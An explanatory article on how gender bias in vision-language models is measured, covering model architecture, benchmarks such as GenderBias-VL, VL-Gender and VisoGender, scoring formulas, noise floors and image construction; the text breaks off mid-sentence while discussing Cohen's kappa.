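# Measuring gender bias in vision-language models: the effects of model size, alignment training and prompt format

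## What is compared when models are scored for gender bias

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes an image and some text and writes text in reply. People use such models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. A model's answers about a person sometimes depend on whether that person looks like a man or a woman, which researchers call gender bias. To compare models, researchers have built test sets that measure this bias as a number, the bias score. The comparison behind the score depends on how the model works and on what the makers of the test meant by bias.

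### How a model reads an image

Most open vision-language models have an image encoder, a language backbone (an existing language model) and a small connector between the two. LLaVA, an open model, is a simple example. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) connected the image encoder CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions, to the language model Vicuna. The encoder divides the image into small square patches and turns them into lists of numbers, Z. The connector, a single matrix W, converts these into vectors H = W·Z, which have the same length as Vicuna's word vectors. Vicuna then receives the picture and question as one sequence of tokens, the units (words or parts of words) in which a language model reads and writes. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL, a later model, patch vectors also enter the language model's context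 like the embedding of any other token.

An image takes up many tokens in that sequence. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, use patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merge each two-by-two block of patches into one token, so an image of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 patches and then 256 tokens. Some older models, such as InstructBLIP, use a more elaborate connector called the Q-Former, in which a set of learned queries extracts information from the image before the backbone receives anything.

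Only text comes out. At each step the backbone gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Bias tests often compare the probability a model assigns to "yes" for photographs of men with the probability it assigns for photographs of women. A tester can read these probabilities without waiting for the model to write an answer.

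Labels such as 7B and 13B give the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, in billions. Some labels cover the whole model and others only part of it. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 by attaching the same kind of encoder to Vicuna models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the label gives only the size of the Vicuna model. InternVL labels cover the whole model, as the parameter counts in *Efficiently Serving Large Multimodal Models Using EPD Disaggregation* (2025) and *InternVL3.5* (2025) show.

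| Model | Image encoder | Language backbone | What the label counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP ViT-L | Vicuna, 7B | Backbone |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.3B | InternLM2.5, 7.7B | Whole model |
| InternVL2-26B | 6B | InternLM2, 20B | Whole model |
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 5.5B | Qwen3, 235.1B | Whole model; 28B active |

The step from InternVL2-8B to InternVL2-26B therefore makes the encoder twenty times as large but the backbone less than three times as large. The smaller models in the family also use backbones from different developers. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) lists a Qwen2 model inside InternVL2-1B, an InternLM2 model inside the 2B version and Microsoft's Phi-3 inside the 4B version. The "A28B" in the last row marks a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. ZAYA1-VL-8B has 9.2 billion parameters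 but uses only 1.4 billion at a time, so it is larger than a conventional 4B model by total parameters but smaller by parameters in use.

### The training stages

The backbone and the encoder are first trained separately, the backbone to predict the next token of a very large body of text and the encoder on images paired with captions. Both can pick up associations between gender and work before they are joined. The backbone has often had further training by then. Vicuna, for example, had already learned to follow written instructions, and the language models inside InternVL2 are mostly "chat" or "instruct" versions.

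The next step joins the encoder to the backbone. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues froze both and trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, until Vicuna could reproduce the captions from the converted image vectors. They compare this to training a "visual tokenizer" for a frozen language model. Papers often call this step "alignment", which can be confusing because "alignment training" more commonly means the two stages that follow.

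Instruction tuning teaches the joined model to do what a user asks. The LLaVA team updated the connector and the backbone together, using 158,000 examples that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates. The training examples affect how a model behaves in a test. The first LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions because its training data had few such questions. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues added question-answering sets with short answers, along with prompts that request a single word or an option letter. The two models were therefore trained very differently for answering a yes/no question about a man's or a woman's character.

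Preference training comes last and moves the model towards answers that people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). LLaVA-RLHF is an early example and, according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), was meant to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the image. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train other abilities. *Youtu-VL* (2026) describes a first round on perception tasks such as counting objects, a second on science and mathematics problems with checkable answers, and a third on general questions about images.

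Not every model goes through every training stage in this order. Shapourian and colleagues stopped before reinforcement learning. Other developers add images while the language model is still in pretraining, so there is no image-free backbone for comparison.

### Three meanings of gender bias

One way to score a model for gender bias is to compare its accuracy for women and men on questions where the picture shows the right answer. For example, a captioning model might often write "the doctor and his patient" under photographs of women doctors but seldom make the opposite mistake. *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) tested for this difference with 690 photographs of people at work. Two captioning models, BLIP-2 and GIT, each chose the right pronoun 84% of the time overall. In pictures of two people, however, GIT was 27 points more accurate for women than for men, while BLIP-2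 was 7 points more accurate for men.

Suppose a recruiter uploads a plain portrait and asks whether the applicant can work under pressure. The portrait doesn't show this, so a model that is more likely to say "yes" for men is attributing the skill by gender. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested 22 open models from 2023 and 2024 with similar questions about character, skills and jobs. The models linked "lead" and "work under pressure" more with men, and "multitask" and "communicate effectively" more with women. They could also answer "unsure", which seems to be the correct reply to every question, but the average rate of "unsure" answers ranged from 9% in one model family to 31% in another.

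In the remaining sense, a model is biased if its answer changes when only the gender of the person shown or described changes. For example, it might answer "pilot" for a photograph of a man in a cockpit, but "flight attendant" when the man is edited into a woman. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenderBias-VL*, built 34,581 such counterfactual pairs from synthetic images and tested 15 open models on them. Changing the gender moved the probability of the correct job by about 3 percentage points on average, and by more than 30 for the worst pairs of jobs in some models. They also measured bias by changing the gender in the picture alone and in the wording alone. Across occupations, these two measures correlated strongly (0.77 on average), whereas the models' biases correlated only weakly (0.26) with those of their own image encoders. Xiao and colleagues infer that most of the bias comes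 from the backbone rather than the image encoder. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the encoder and backbone may have learned from similar material.

A model can do well by one of these meanings of bias and badly by another. For example, it might recognise male and female doctors equally well but call more of the men arrogant. Which gender the model favours can also depend on the meaning used. Hall and colleagues found that CLIP, used on its own, matched women to the right pronoun more accurately than it did men, but ranked pictures of men higher when the search phrase was neutral. A claim that one model is more biased than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the meaning of bias.

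### Is a model that mirrors the labour market biased?

The jobs that models associate with men and women usually reflect the real workforce. In the 22-model study, the most male-linked jobs included carpenter and the most female-linked included hairdresser. In 2023, women made up 3.1% of carpenters and 92.1% of hairdressers in the US. Xiao and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.68 between occupational bias in the models they tested and US labour statistics. Such figures can be read as evidence that models have learned accurate facts about the world or that they stereotype people by gender.

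Gendered guesses about jobs can be defended on factual grounds. Most hairdressers in the United States are women, and a model that denied this would be wrong. If a picture is ambiguous and the question forces a choice between two jobs, it is reasonable to guess from the statistics. Suppressing group differences everywhere also causes errors. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini image generator produced Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to, and Google suspended the service. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) add in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a model has to know an association, such as that between women and shopping, to recognise the stereotype.

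The opposing argument is that a statistic describes a group, while the question usually concerns one person. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) treats applying group statistics to individuals as a familiar error of human judgement. The error has consequences if an employer uses such a model to help decide who suits a job. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025), a study of text models, argues that they should put factual accuracy above reproducing real-world imbalances. Both sides therefore appeal to accuracy, the first about the workforce and the second about the individual.

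Huang and colleagues show that a single set of answers cannot satisfy both standards fully. Take questions with two options, and let a be the share of answers that match the statistics. The evenness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, can then be at most

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

which is 1 when a is 0.5, about 0.47 when a is 0.9, and 0 when every answer matches. The conflict holds only for answers to the same questions. A model may perfectly well give the statistic when someone asks about the workforce and decline to guess when someone asks about a stranger, and their checklist asks for roughly this. Many tests do not make clear which kind of question they are asking. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that more than half leave open whether the answer should show the world as it is or as it should be. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal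 (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, avoid the problem by scoring models against both standards, with official figures from four countries.

Defending a model's gender associations as accurate also requires them to match the real workforce closely, and a correlation shows only that jobs fall in a similar order. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared GPT-2, an early text-only model, with US data. In jobs where women hold under a quarter of posts, GPT-2 put the share of women 8.7 points too high on average, an error towards equality. But the five jobs it gave women most often made up 41% of its answers about women, compared with 17% for the top five in the real workforce. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) found that text models' job choices followed people's beliefs about men's and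 women's work more closely than the employment figures. Also, the share of women among carpenters is hardly evidence of whether the person in a portrait would make a good carpenter. The charge of bias seems to me stronger than the defence from accuracy on questions of that sort, but it has little force on questions about the workforce.

### Perceived gender and what two labels leave out

Testers seldom know how the people in their images identify, so they use perceived gender, which an annotator or a classifier assigns from appearance. Hall and colleagues labelled their photographs themselves, using facial features, clothing, hair and similar signals, and they warn that the labels may not match the person's own identity. Xiao and colleagues used CLIP to classify their synthetic images as female or male and discarded those that did not match the intended gender. A filter like this probably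 favours people whose appearance is conventional.

All three test sets use only two gender labels, so they have no category for non-binary people and may put a transgender person in the wrong one. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that none of 22 language models produced a neopronoun, such as "xe", unless the prompt contained one. A test that compares "his" with "her" cannot detect this failure. Hall and colleagues point out that a high score on their test requires a model to be good at recognising gender from appearance, an ability that others could use for surveillance.

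### Why people compare open models

Anyone can download an open model, run it on the same images as other models and read its answer probabilities, which commercial services generally withhold. Someone choosing a model to caption a photo archive may want the least biased one that runs on the available hardware. A developer who wants to know how a training method affected bias can compare LLaVA-1.5-13B with LLaVA-RLHF. Others want to know whether larger models are less biased, and compare LLaVA-1.5-7B with the 13B version. Xiao and colleagues made both LLaVA comparisons.

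The main difficulty is that a bias score reflects both a model's associations and its ability to see the picture, read the question and answer in the required form. Among the 15 models tested by Xiao and colleagues, Kosmos-2 had the lowest bias, but it answered only 49.6% of two-option questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. Text models raise a similar problem. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the factual half of the benchmark by Wang and colleagues because a wrong answer there may come from missing knowledge as easily as from a failure to recognise that groups differ.

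## Choosing a test and a score

After defining gender bias, a tester needs a set of questions and a rule for turning thousands of answers into one number. GenderBias-VL, VL-Gender and VisoGender each provide both. How well a model scores can depend on the rule, even when its answers stay the same. InternLM-XComposer2, an open model from 2024, had the third-highest bias of the 15 models that Xiao and colleagues tested with GenderBias-VL, but the second-best result on their combined measure of bias and accuracy.

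### GenderBias-VL: swapping the gender in a question about jobs

Xiao and colleagues built GenderBias-VL from 248 occupations in US labour statistics, which they sorted into mostly male and mostly female. They then looked for pairs, one job from each group, that a viewer might confuse, such as chief executive and executive secretary. They used CLIP to measure the similarity of the job names and of generated pictures of people doing the jobs. A pair had to be at least as similar as the least similar of five well-known stereotyped pairs, and no job could have more than ten partners. This left 486 pairs covering 177 occupations, 85 of them mostly male and 92 mostly female.

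Each question shows one person at work and offers the two jobs of a pair as options A and B. Its counterfactual version swaps the gender in both the picture and the question. There are 34,581 question pairs, or about 71 for each pair of jobs. In the journal version of December 2025, Xiao and colleagues raised the number of open models from 15 to 19.

The calculation starts with a single job. For pictures of people doing job j,

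bias(j) = average of [P(j | man) − P(j | woman)]

where P(j | man) is the probability that the model gives to the correct job when the person is a man. The average runs over all the counterfactual pairs for that job. For a mostly male job m and a mostly female job f, the bias of the pair is

B(m, f) = ½ × [bias(m) − bias(f)]

This example uses invented numbers for the pair pilot and flight attendant. For pictures of pilots, a model gives "pilot" a probability of 0.80 when the person is a man and 0.70 when the person is a woman, so bias(pilot) is 0.10. For pictures of flight attendants, it gives "flight attendant" 0.60 for a man and 0.76 for a woman, so bias(flight attendant) is −0.16. The bias of the pair is ½ × (0.10 + 0.16) = 0.13. Since there are only two options, any probability that "flight attendant" loses goes to "pilot". Changing the person from a woman to a man therefore moves 13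 percentage points of probability towards "pilot", averaged over the two sets of pictures. The score is positive when the bias follows the stereotype and negative when it goes against it.

Because the formula subtracts one job's bias from the other's, a model that recognised both jobs better in men, with a bias of 0.10 for each, would have a B of zero. GenderBias-VL therefore detects stereotyping about who does which job, but it can miss a model that is less accurate on pictures of women in general.

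Three numbers then summarise the whole test:

- overall bias = average of |B| over the 486 pairs
- maximum bias = the largest |B|
- Ipss = average of accuracy × (1 − |B|)

Taking absolute values stops a pair that follows the stereotype from cancelling one that goes against it. The maximum is useful for finding large biases that an average can hide. InternLM-XComposer2 had an overall bias of 6.3 points, but its bias for the pair dentist and dental hygienist was 37 points. Other models also had biases concentrated in certain pairs. Across the 15 models and the different versions of the test, the 50 most biased pairs for each model averaged 9.25 points, about three times the average for all pairs.

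Ipss, which stands for "idealized paired stereotype bias test score", is harder to use. If the model in the worked example got 85% of the questions about pilots and flight attendants right, its Ipss for that pair would be 0.85 × 0.87, or about 0.74. Accuracy varies much more between models than bias does, so a ranking by Ipss is mostly a ranking by accuracy. In the main test, accuracy ranged from about 50% to 78%, while overall bias ranged from 0.2 to 7 points. LLaMA-Adapter-v2 had a bias of 0.6 points and an Ipss of 55, while InternLM-XComposer2 had ten times as much bias but a higher Ipss of 73. Anyone interested in bias would do better to read accuracy and bias separately.

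### VL-Gender: counting the items that differ

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues built the VL-Gender test for their study of 22 open models, *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The test has 5,000 photographs, balanced by gender, and 81 items: 20 personality traits (ten positive and ten negative), 21 work skills and 40 occupations. The model sees a photograph and a question about one item, such as whether the person is arrogant, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" listed as options A, B and C. The tester records the probability the model gives to the letter for "yes". Each group of items has 648 possible wordings, so that a result doesn't depend on one phrase.

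For each item, the tester averages the probability of "yes" separately for photographs of men and photographs of women. A two-sample t-test then gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the true averages were equal. An item counts as biased if p is below 0.001, and the model's score is the share of items that count as biased.

This rule rarely labels an item biased by chance. If a model made no distinction between men and women, the rule would label an average of about 0.08 items out of 81 as biased, so the model's score should be almost exactly zero.

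The weakness is that a gap of 2 points and a gap of 40 points each add one item to the count. Whether a small gap counts at all depends on the number of photographs. For two groups of n photographs each,

t = d × √(n/2)

where d, known as Cohen's d, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the values within a group. Say a model is 2 points more likely to call men arrogant, and its probabilities vary from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then d is 0.1. With 500 photographs of each gender, t is about 1.6, p is about 0.11 and the item doesn't count. With 2,500 of each, t is about 3.5, p is about 0.0004 and it does. The model is the same in both cases. Two shares of biased items are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of photographs, and a large enough collection would push most models towards 100%.

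The scores for personality traits are near that ceiling. All 22 models had significant differences on more than 65% of traits. Bunny-8B and BakLLaVA were the most biased at 95%, followed by LLaVA-RLHF-13B and Phi-3.5-Vision at 90%, but with 20 traits in the list, that difference is a single trait. Girrbach and colleagues also plot the size of the gaps for the most affected items, which better shows how strongly the models lean. However, the plots average the gaps over each model family, so opposite leanings in two models from the same family would partly cancel out.

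The score also doesn't reflect how often a model says "yes" overall, so a model that declines to judge strangers and a model that calls all of them arrogant both score zero. A damaged model can also score well. In one experiment on five of the models, Girrbach and colleagues inserted 20 trained vectors into the prompt to reduce bias. The share of skills with a significant difference fell from 48% to 2%, and the share of occupations fell from 56% to 15%. But the models' average result on MMBench, a general test of answering questions about images, also fell, from 0.60 to 0.24. Some of the apparent reduction in bias may therefore have come from the models becoming less able to process the questions.

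### VisoGender: choosing between "his" and "her"

The questions in VisoGender have correct answers. A captioning model receives a photograph and the beginning of a caption, such as "The doctor and", and the tester compares the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. For each occupation o, Hall and colleagues define the gap as

Δ(o) = accuracy for men − accuracy for women

Of the 690 photographs, 230 show one person with an object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope, and 460 add a second person, such as a patient. The second person makes the task harder because the model must work out which of the two is the doctor. BLIP-2's accuracy fell from 92% on photographs of one person to 60% when doctor and patient differed in gender, and GIT's fell from 96% to 48%.

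Each of the 23 occupations has only five photographs for each combination of genders, so one wrong pronoun in the single-person part moves an occupation's gap by 20 points. Results for one occupation are nearly worthless on their own, and even the pooled gaps need careful interpretation.

Much of VisoGender soon became easy for newer models. Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *debiaSAE* that a good test of bias must be impossible to solve without the image and hard enough to produce errors. They gave VisoGender to three versions of LLaVA-1.6 as a choice between complete captions, and all three scored between 96% and 99% on the single-person photographs. Scores that high leave little room for a gap between genders. LLaVA-1.6-34B had a gap of under 2 points on those photographs, although it showed significant gender differences for 80% of occupations on VL-Gender.

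Sasse and colleagues made the test harder by putting false information into the question, for example by describing a male doctor with a female patient as "a woman helping a man". On the single-person photographs, accuracy fell from 99% to 93% for the Mistral-based LLaVA-1.6 and from 96% to 62% for the 7B Vicuna-based version. A model that makes these errors may simply be relying more on the text than on the picture, so I would hesitate to read the new gaps as gender bias in the original sense.

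The original version is still hard for some models. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) used the next-word method on six models and found single-person gaps from 1.5 to 27.5 points and two-person gaps from 3.4 to 45.4. MiniCPM-o 2.6 had the largest gaps, in favour of men, and Phi-3.5-Vision had the next largest, in favour of women. The method may explain some of the difference from the LLaVA results, since picking a caption from a list is a different task from continuing one.

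Chance could explain the small gaps in the study. Xiang and colleagues set aside part of VisoGender for worked examples, which left 69 single-person photographs of each gender, so one photograph changes a model's score for that gender by 1.45 points. The gap is one photograph for Idefics3, two for Qwen-VL and Qwen3-VL, in opposite directions, and three for InternVL3.5. If a model is right 95% of the time for both genders, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 7 points either way. Chance could also explain why three of the six models switched from favouring one gender to favouring the other between two captioning sets, because each had a gap of only 0.84 points in the smaller set, which is one caption out of 119. MiniCPM-o and Phi-3.5-Vision provide much better evidence that a model's bias depends on the task, because they had large gaps on VisoGender but gaps of under 1 point in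 captioning.

Xiang and colleagues count a caption as correct if it mentions no gender, so a model that always writes "person" gets a perfect score. A photo archive may want such captions, but the score doesn't measure how well the model would do if it had to choose a pronoun.

### Averages that let opposite biases cancel

A single gap computed over all of VisoGender is signed, as is the average over occupations that Sasse and colleagues use, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model is 40 points more accurate for male engineers than for female engineers, and 40 points more accurate for female nurses than for male nurses, the average gap is zero even though its errors fit the stereotype in both jobs.

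Something similar happened with BLIP-2, whose overall gap in two-person photographs was small. When Hall and colleagues looked at occupations separately, they found that the gap followed the gender makeup of the US workforce. The model was better at recognising men in jobs that few women hold, and better at recognising women in jobs that many women hold. The signed average shows whether the model misgenders women more often than men overall, but to find stereotyping, a tester has to look at the gaps job by job or compare them with the workforce figures.

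The sign of a gap also causes mistakes. Hall and colleagues subtract women's accuracy from men's, so a positive gap favours men. Xiang and colleagues subtract women's error rate from men's, so a positive gap favours women. Sasse and colleagues write that a positive value means higher accuracy for women, but their results suggest the opposite. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the female option 95% of the time in their test, yet its gap is −0.92. Before comparing results across studies, researchers can use a model with an obvious preference, like this one, to check the sign.

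### Probabilities and final answers

If every picture gave exactly the probabilities in the invented pilot example, the correct job would always have a probability above 0.5, so the model would answer every question correctly for both men and women. Its bias would be 13 points when measured by probability but zero when measured by final answer. Conversely, if "pilot" has a probability of 0.51 for a man and 0.49 for a woman, a difference of only 2 points reverses the answer.

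Xiao and colleagues scored several models both ways on the version of GenderBias-VL that changes only the picture. All figures here are in percentage points.

| Model | Overall bias, by probability | Overall bias, by final answer | Maximum, by probability | Maximum, by final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 11.3 | 18.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.6 | 2.4 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
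| LLaVA-RLHF | 3.0 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 21.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.2 | 5.7 | 18.0 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 3.4 | 4.5 | 17.6 | 25.6 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 7.2 | 9.9 | 37.8 | 56.9 |

Scoring by probability and scoring by final answer rank the models in a broadly similar order, but the gaps between models differ. InstructBLIP has twice the bias of LLaVA-1.5-7B by probability and nearly seven times as much by final answer. It also swaps ranks with LLaVA-1.6-13B. LLaVA-1.5-7B probably scores low on final answers because it picks the same option letter almost regardless of the picture, so a small shift in probability seldom changes its choice.

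Users see a model's final answers, and testers can use them to score commercial services as well as open models. Xiao and colleagues scored GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro this way on ten of the most biased pairs of jobs, so those results don't belong in the same ranking as the probability scores of open models. For open models, probabilities show leanings that don't appear in the final answers, and testers need fewer questions to measure them.

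Even probabilities can hide a leaning when a model is nearly certain. A fall from 0.999 to 0.990 is less than one percentage point, but it cuts the odds from 999:1 to 99:1. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered different layers of vision-language models and measured the effect on the answer. The effect was the same for every layer when measured in probabilities, but differed clearly between layers when measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. When a model is very confident, a tester can compare the logits of the two options as a check.

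### Why an unbiased model can score above zero

The average absolute value of B would be above zero even if a model had no gender bias for any of the 486 pairs of jobs in GenderBias-VL. Editing a picture changes more than the gender, and each pair of jobs has a limited number of pictures, so some measured values of B would fall a little above zero and others a little below. Taking absolute values makes them all positive, so they cannot cancel out in the average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that this upward error affects the average and the maximum of absolute differences between groups, and find it in simulations of the other common summary scores they examined. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is never smaller than the absolute value of the average.

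The size of the error is easy to estimate. If the noise in B follows a normal distribution with standard error s, its average absolute value is

s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × s

Suppose that incidental changes in the pictures move the probability of the correct job with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure). With about 71 question pairs for each pair of jobs, s is 15/√71, or 1.8 points, and the test would still measure an overall bias of about 1.4 points in an unbiased model, which is the noise floor. The maximum would be nearly 6 points, because it is the largest of 486 results. LLaVA-1.5-7B's overall bias in the main test was 1.85 points. Without knowing how much its probabilities vary from one picture to the next, a reader can't tell how much of that is bias.

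Final answers are even noisier. Xiao and colleagues list a random model as a baseline with a bias of zero, which is right for a model that always gives both options a probability of 0.5. But if a model chose each answer by coin toss, and each answer counted as 1 or 0 in the same formula, chance alone would give it an overall bias of about 6.7 points, which is higher than InstructBLIP's in the table.

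The floor also differs between models, which makes it a problem for comparisons. A model whose probabilities vary a lot when the background changes will look more biased than a steadier one, even if gender affects neither model's probabilities.

### Measuring the noise

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score depends on which pictures are in the test. The tester randomly draws a new set of the same size from the existing pictures, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, and recalculates the score. They repeat both steps perhaps 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to CLIP-type encoders, using 220 photographs of faces and short descriptions of work and everyday activities. Their score for each description was its average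 similarity to the men's faces minus its average similarity to the women's.

The ordinary bootstrap works well for a signed gap like that one, but it can fail badly for an average of absolute values or any other score that noise pushes upwards. Each resample adds new noise to the noise already in the original sample, so the whole interval moves up. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups and calculated 95% intervals for the variance in accuracy between groups. The ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true value in at most 15% of runs, and in none when the groups were truly equal.

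Their remedy is to subtract the noise. Squared estimates are too large by the square of their standard error, on average, so the corrected variance is

variance between the groups' measured accuracies − average squared standard error

Inside a bootstrap, the tester has to subtract roughly twice as much, because resampling adds noise a second time. With this change, the intervals contained the true value in 93% to nearly 100% of runs. Lum and colleagues also tried it on a model that predicts income from census records. The ordinary intervals showed clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in how often the model correctly identified high earners, while the corrected intervals included zero. The same idea applies to GenderBias-VL, with pairs of jobs in place of groups. The tester averages the squares of B, subtracts the average squared standard error, and takes the square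 root if the result is positive.

A label-swap test estimates the noise floor directly, without a formula. The tester pools all the photographs, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates the score as if these groups were men and women. Any difference between the groups then comes from chance, so repeating this many times shows what scores to expect when gender plays no part. Konavoor and colleagues report average absolute scores of 0.19 to 0.21 with random labels and 0.35 to 0.42 with the real ones, so by their figures about half of the apparent bias was noise. These figures may be unreliable, because five of the six intervals that they print for categories of work don't contain the corresponding estimate, which suggests an error in the calculation or the table.

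Both methods need a small change for counterfactual pairs. A label swap should keep each pair of pictures together and randomly choose which picture is labelled as the man. A bootstrap should draw whole pairs, along with all their questions, because GenderBias-VL uses each of its 5,924 pairs in about six questions, with different jobs as the wrong option. Drawing single questions would treat these related answers as independent and make the interval too narrow.

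The most useful interval for comparing two models is the one for the difference between their scores, since their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is well established. The tester calculates both scores on each new sample and subtracts one from the other. Because both models are tested on the same pictures, an unusual sample tends to shift their scores in the same direction, and the subtraction removes much of that noise.

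Papers should report the size of a gap along with its interval. Zhao and colleagues give a bootstrap interval and Cohen's d with their estimates, so readers can see how certain an effect is and how large it is compared with the ordinary variation in a model's answers. But a model that gives almost the same probability to everyone can have a large d from a gap of a fraction of a percentage point, so the table should also include the gap in percentage points.

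None of these calculations can detect a flaw that runs through the whole collection. If the men in the pictures wear suits more often than the women do, every bootstrap sample will have the same imbalance, and a label swap will detect a real difference between the groups but won't show that clothing caused it. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that hiding a tenth of the objects in the photographs, or slightly blurring the background, changed the bias scores of models that write text by up to 175%. Two of the four photograph collections in that study, MIAP and PHASE, are also sources for VL-Gender.

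## Choosing the images

A tester can use photographs of real people, or generated pairs of pictures in which an editing model has changed the person's gender. Real photographs resemble the images that people upload, but the men and women in them also differ in clothes, setting and expression. Such a difference, a suit for example, is a confounder if it goes along with gender and also affects the model's answer. Generated pairs hold most confounders constant, but the editing can introduce other differences. Of the nine studies that Girrbach and colleagues compare, including their own, four used real photographs and five used generated images.

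### How GenderBias-VL makes its pairs

Xiao and colleagues begin with a job and a gender, such as "a female chief executive". They use ChatGPT to write five descriptions of such a person, and Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image diffusion model, to generate 20 pictures from each description. They then edit each of the 100 pictures with another model, InstructPix2Pix, which follows a short instruction such as "turn her into a male" and keeps much of the original picture.

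Xiao and colleagues use an object detector to drop any picture that doesn't show exactly one person. Both the original and the edited picture must also pass the CLIP gender filter. They keep at most 20 pairs for each combination of job and gender. With 177 jobs and two genders, that would allow 7,080 pairs, but the test has only 5,924, so for some combinations fewer than 20 of the 100 pictures seem to have passed.

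The edit can change more than gender. If the editing model has learned that men in hospitals are usually surgeons, it might change a nurse's tunic into a surgical gown when it turns the nurse into a man. A vision-language model that correctly identifies the clothes will then move probability from "nurse" to "surgeon" and be scored as biased. Neither filter would catch the mistake, because the picture still shows one person of the intended gender.

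Xiao and colleagues protect the score against general damage from editing by editing pictures of men into women and pictures of women into men. Suppose a model is 4 points less confident about the job in any edited picture. Pairs that began with a man then make the model look 4 points more biased towards men, and pairs that began with a woman make it look 4 points less so. These errors cancel out if there are equal numbers of each, but if the filters leave 20 pairs that began with a man and 10 that began with a woman, an error of 1.3 points remains for that job.

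The CLIP filter has biases too. On the version of the test that changes only the picture, the same CLIP model had an overall bias of 9.1 points when measured by final answer, compared with 0.9 to 4.5 for four LLaVA models. That result concerns recognising jobs, but the same associations could affect how CLIP classifies gender. For example, it might reject women with short hair more often if they are carpenters than if they are hairdressers. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline may contain hidden biases. Users of the test could check whether the filter treats jobs differently by hand-labelling a sample of accepted and rejected pictures.

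### Editing only the face

A newer method edits real photographs, changing as little as possible. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six jobs. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro image model make ten versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and five racial groups, and instructed it to keep the clothes, pose, expression, lighting and background the same.

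The edits mostly stayed within the face, where the average change was 0.141, compared with 0.022 elsewhere in the picture. But the expression changed in 12.1% of the images, and some had a man's face on a woman's body or the reverse. Chen and colleagues checked whether this mismatch affected models' estimates of the person's salary. Men's estimated salaries were 11.2% higher than women's in versions that matched the original person's gender, and 14.8% higher in versions that didn't.

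The first figure is weak evidence on its own, because the matching men and women come from different photographs, with different clothes and settings. The second is more informative because it comes from photographs of women with men's faces and photographs of men with women's faces. The gap should have reversed in these images if clothing and setting were the main cause, so the face seems to cause most of it.

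Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on these images with its answers on VisBias, a set of uncontrolled real photographs. They measured how far the spread of answers for each gender was from the spread for everyone. For men, this distance fell from 11.7 to 4.7 on salary and from 7.0 to 0.8 on education, and it also fell for women. Confounders probably explain part of the difference, but the two sets also show different people. The face-only set has only eight original photographs for each job, which is too few to conclude much about any one occupation.

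### Removing photographs that show a job

VL-Gender uses real photographs, and some of its questions are about whether the person shown would suit a certain job. A nurse's uniform would be a good reason to answer "yes" for "nurse", so Girrbach and colleagues tried to remove all photographs with visible signs of an occupation. They took images from four collections (FairFace, MIAP, PHASE and PATA), left out children and teenagers, and cropped the MIAP and PHASE images to a single person.

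They then gave all 204,671 images to InternVL2-40B, a model they did not otherwise test, and asked whether each showed a recognisable job. They removed every image for which the probability of "yes" was above 0.25. This threshold is cautious, since it also removes many images that, by the model's estimate, probably show no job. It excluded nearly half of PATA but very few of FairFace's tightly cropped faces.

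To check the filter, Girrbach and colleagues put the same question to GPT-4V and compared the two models on 5,971 images. They agreed on 90%. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the study also reports Cohen's kappa:

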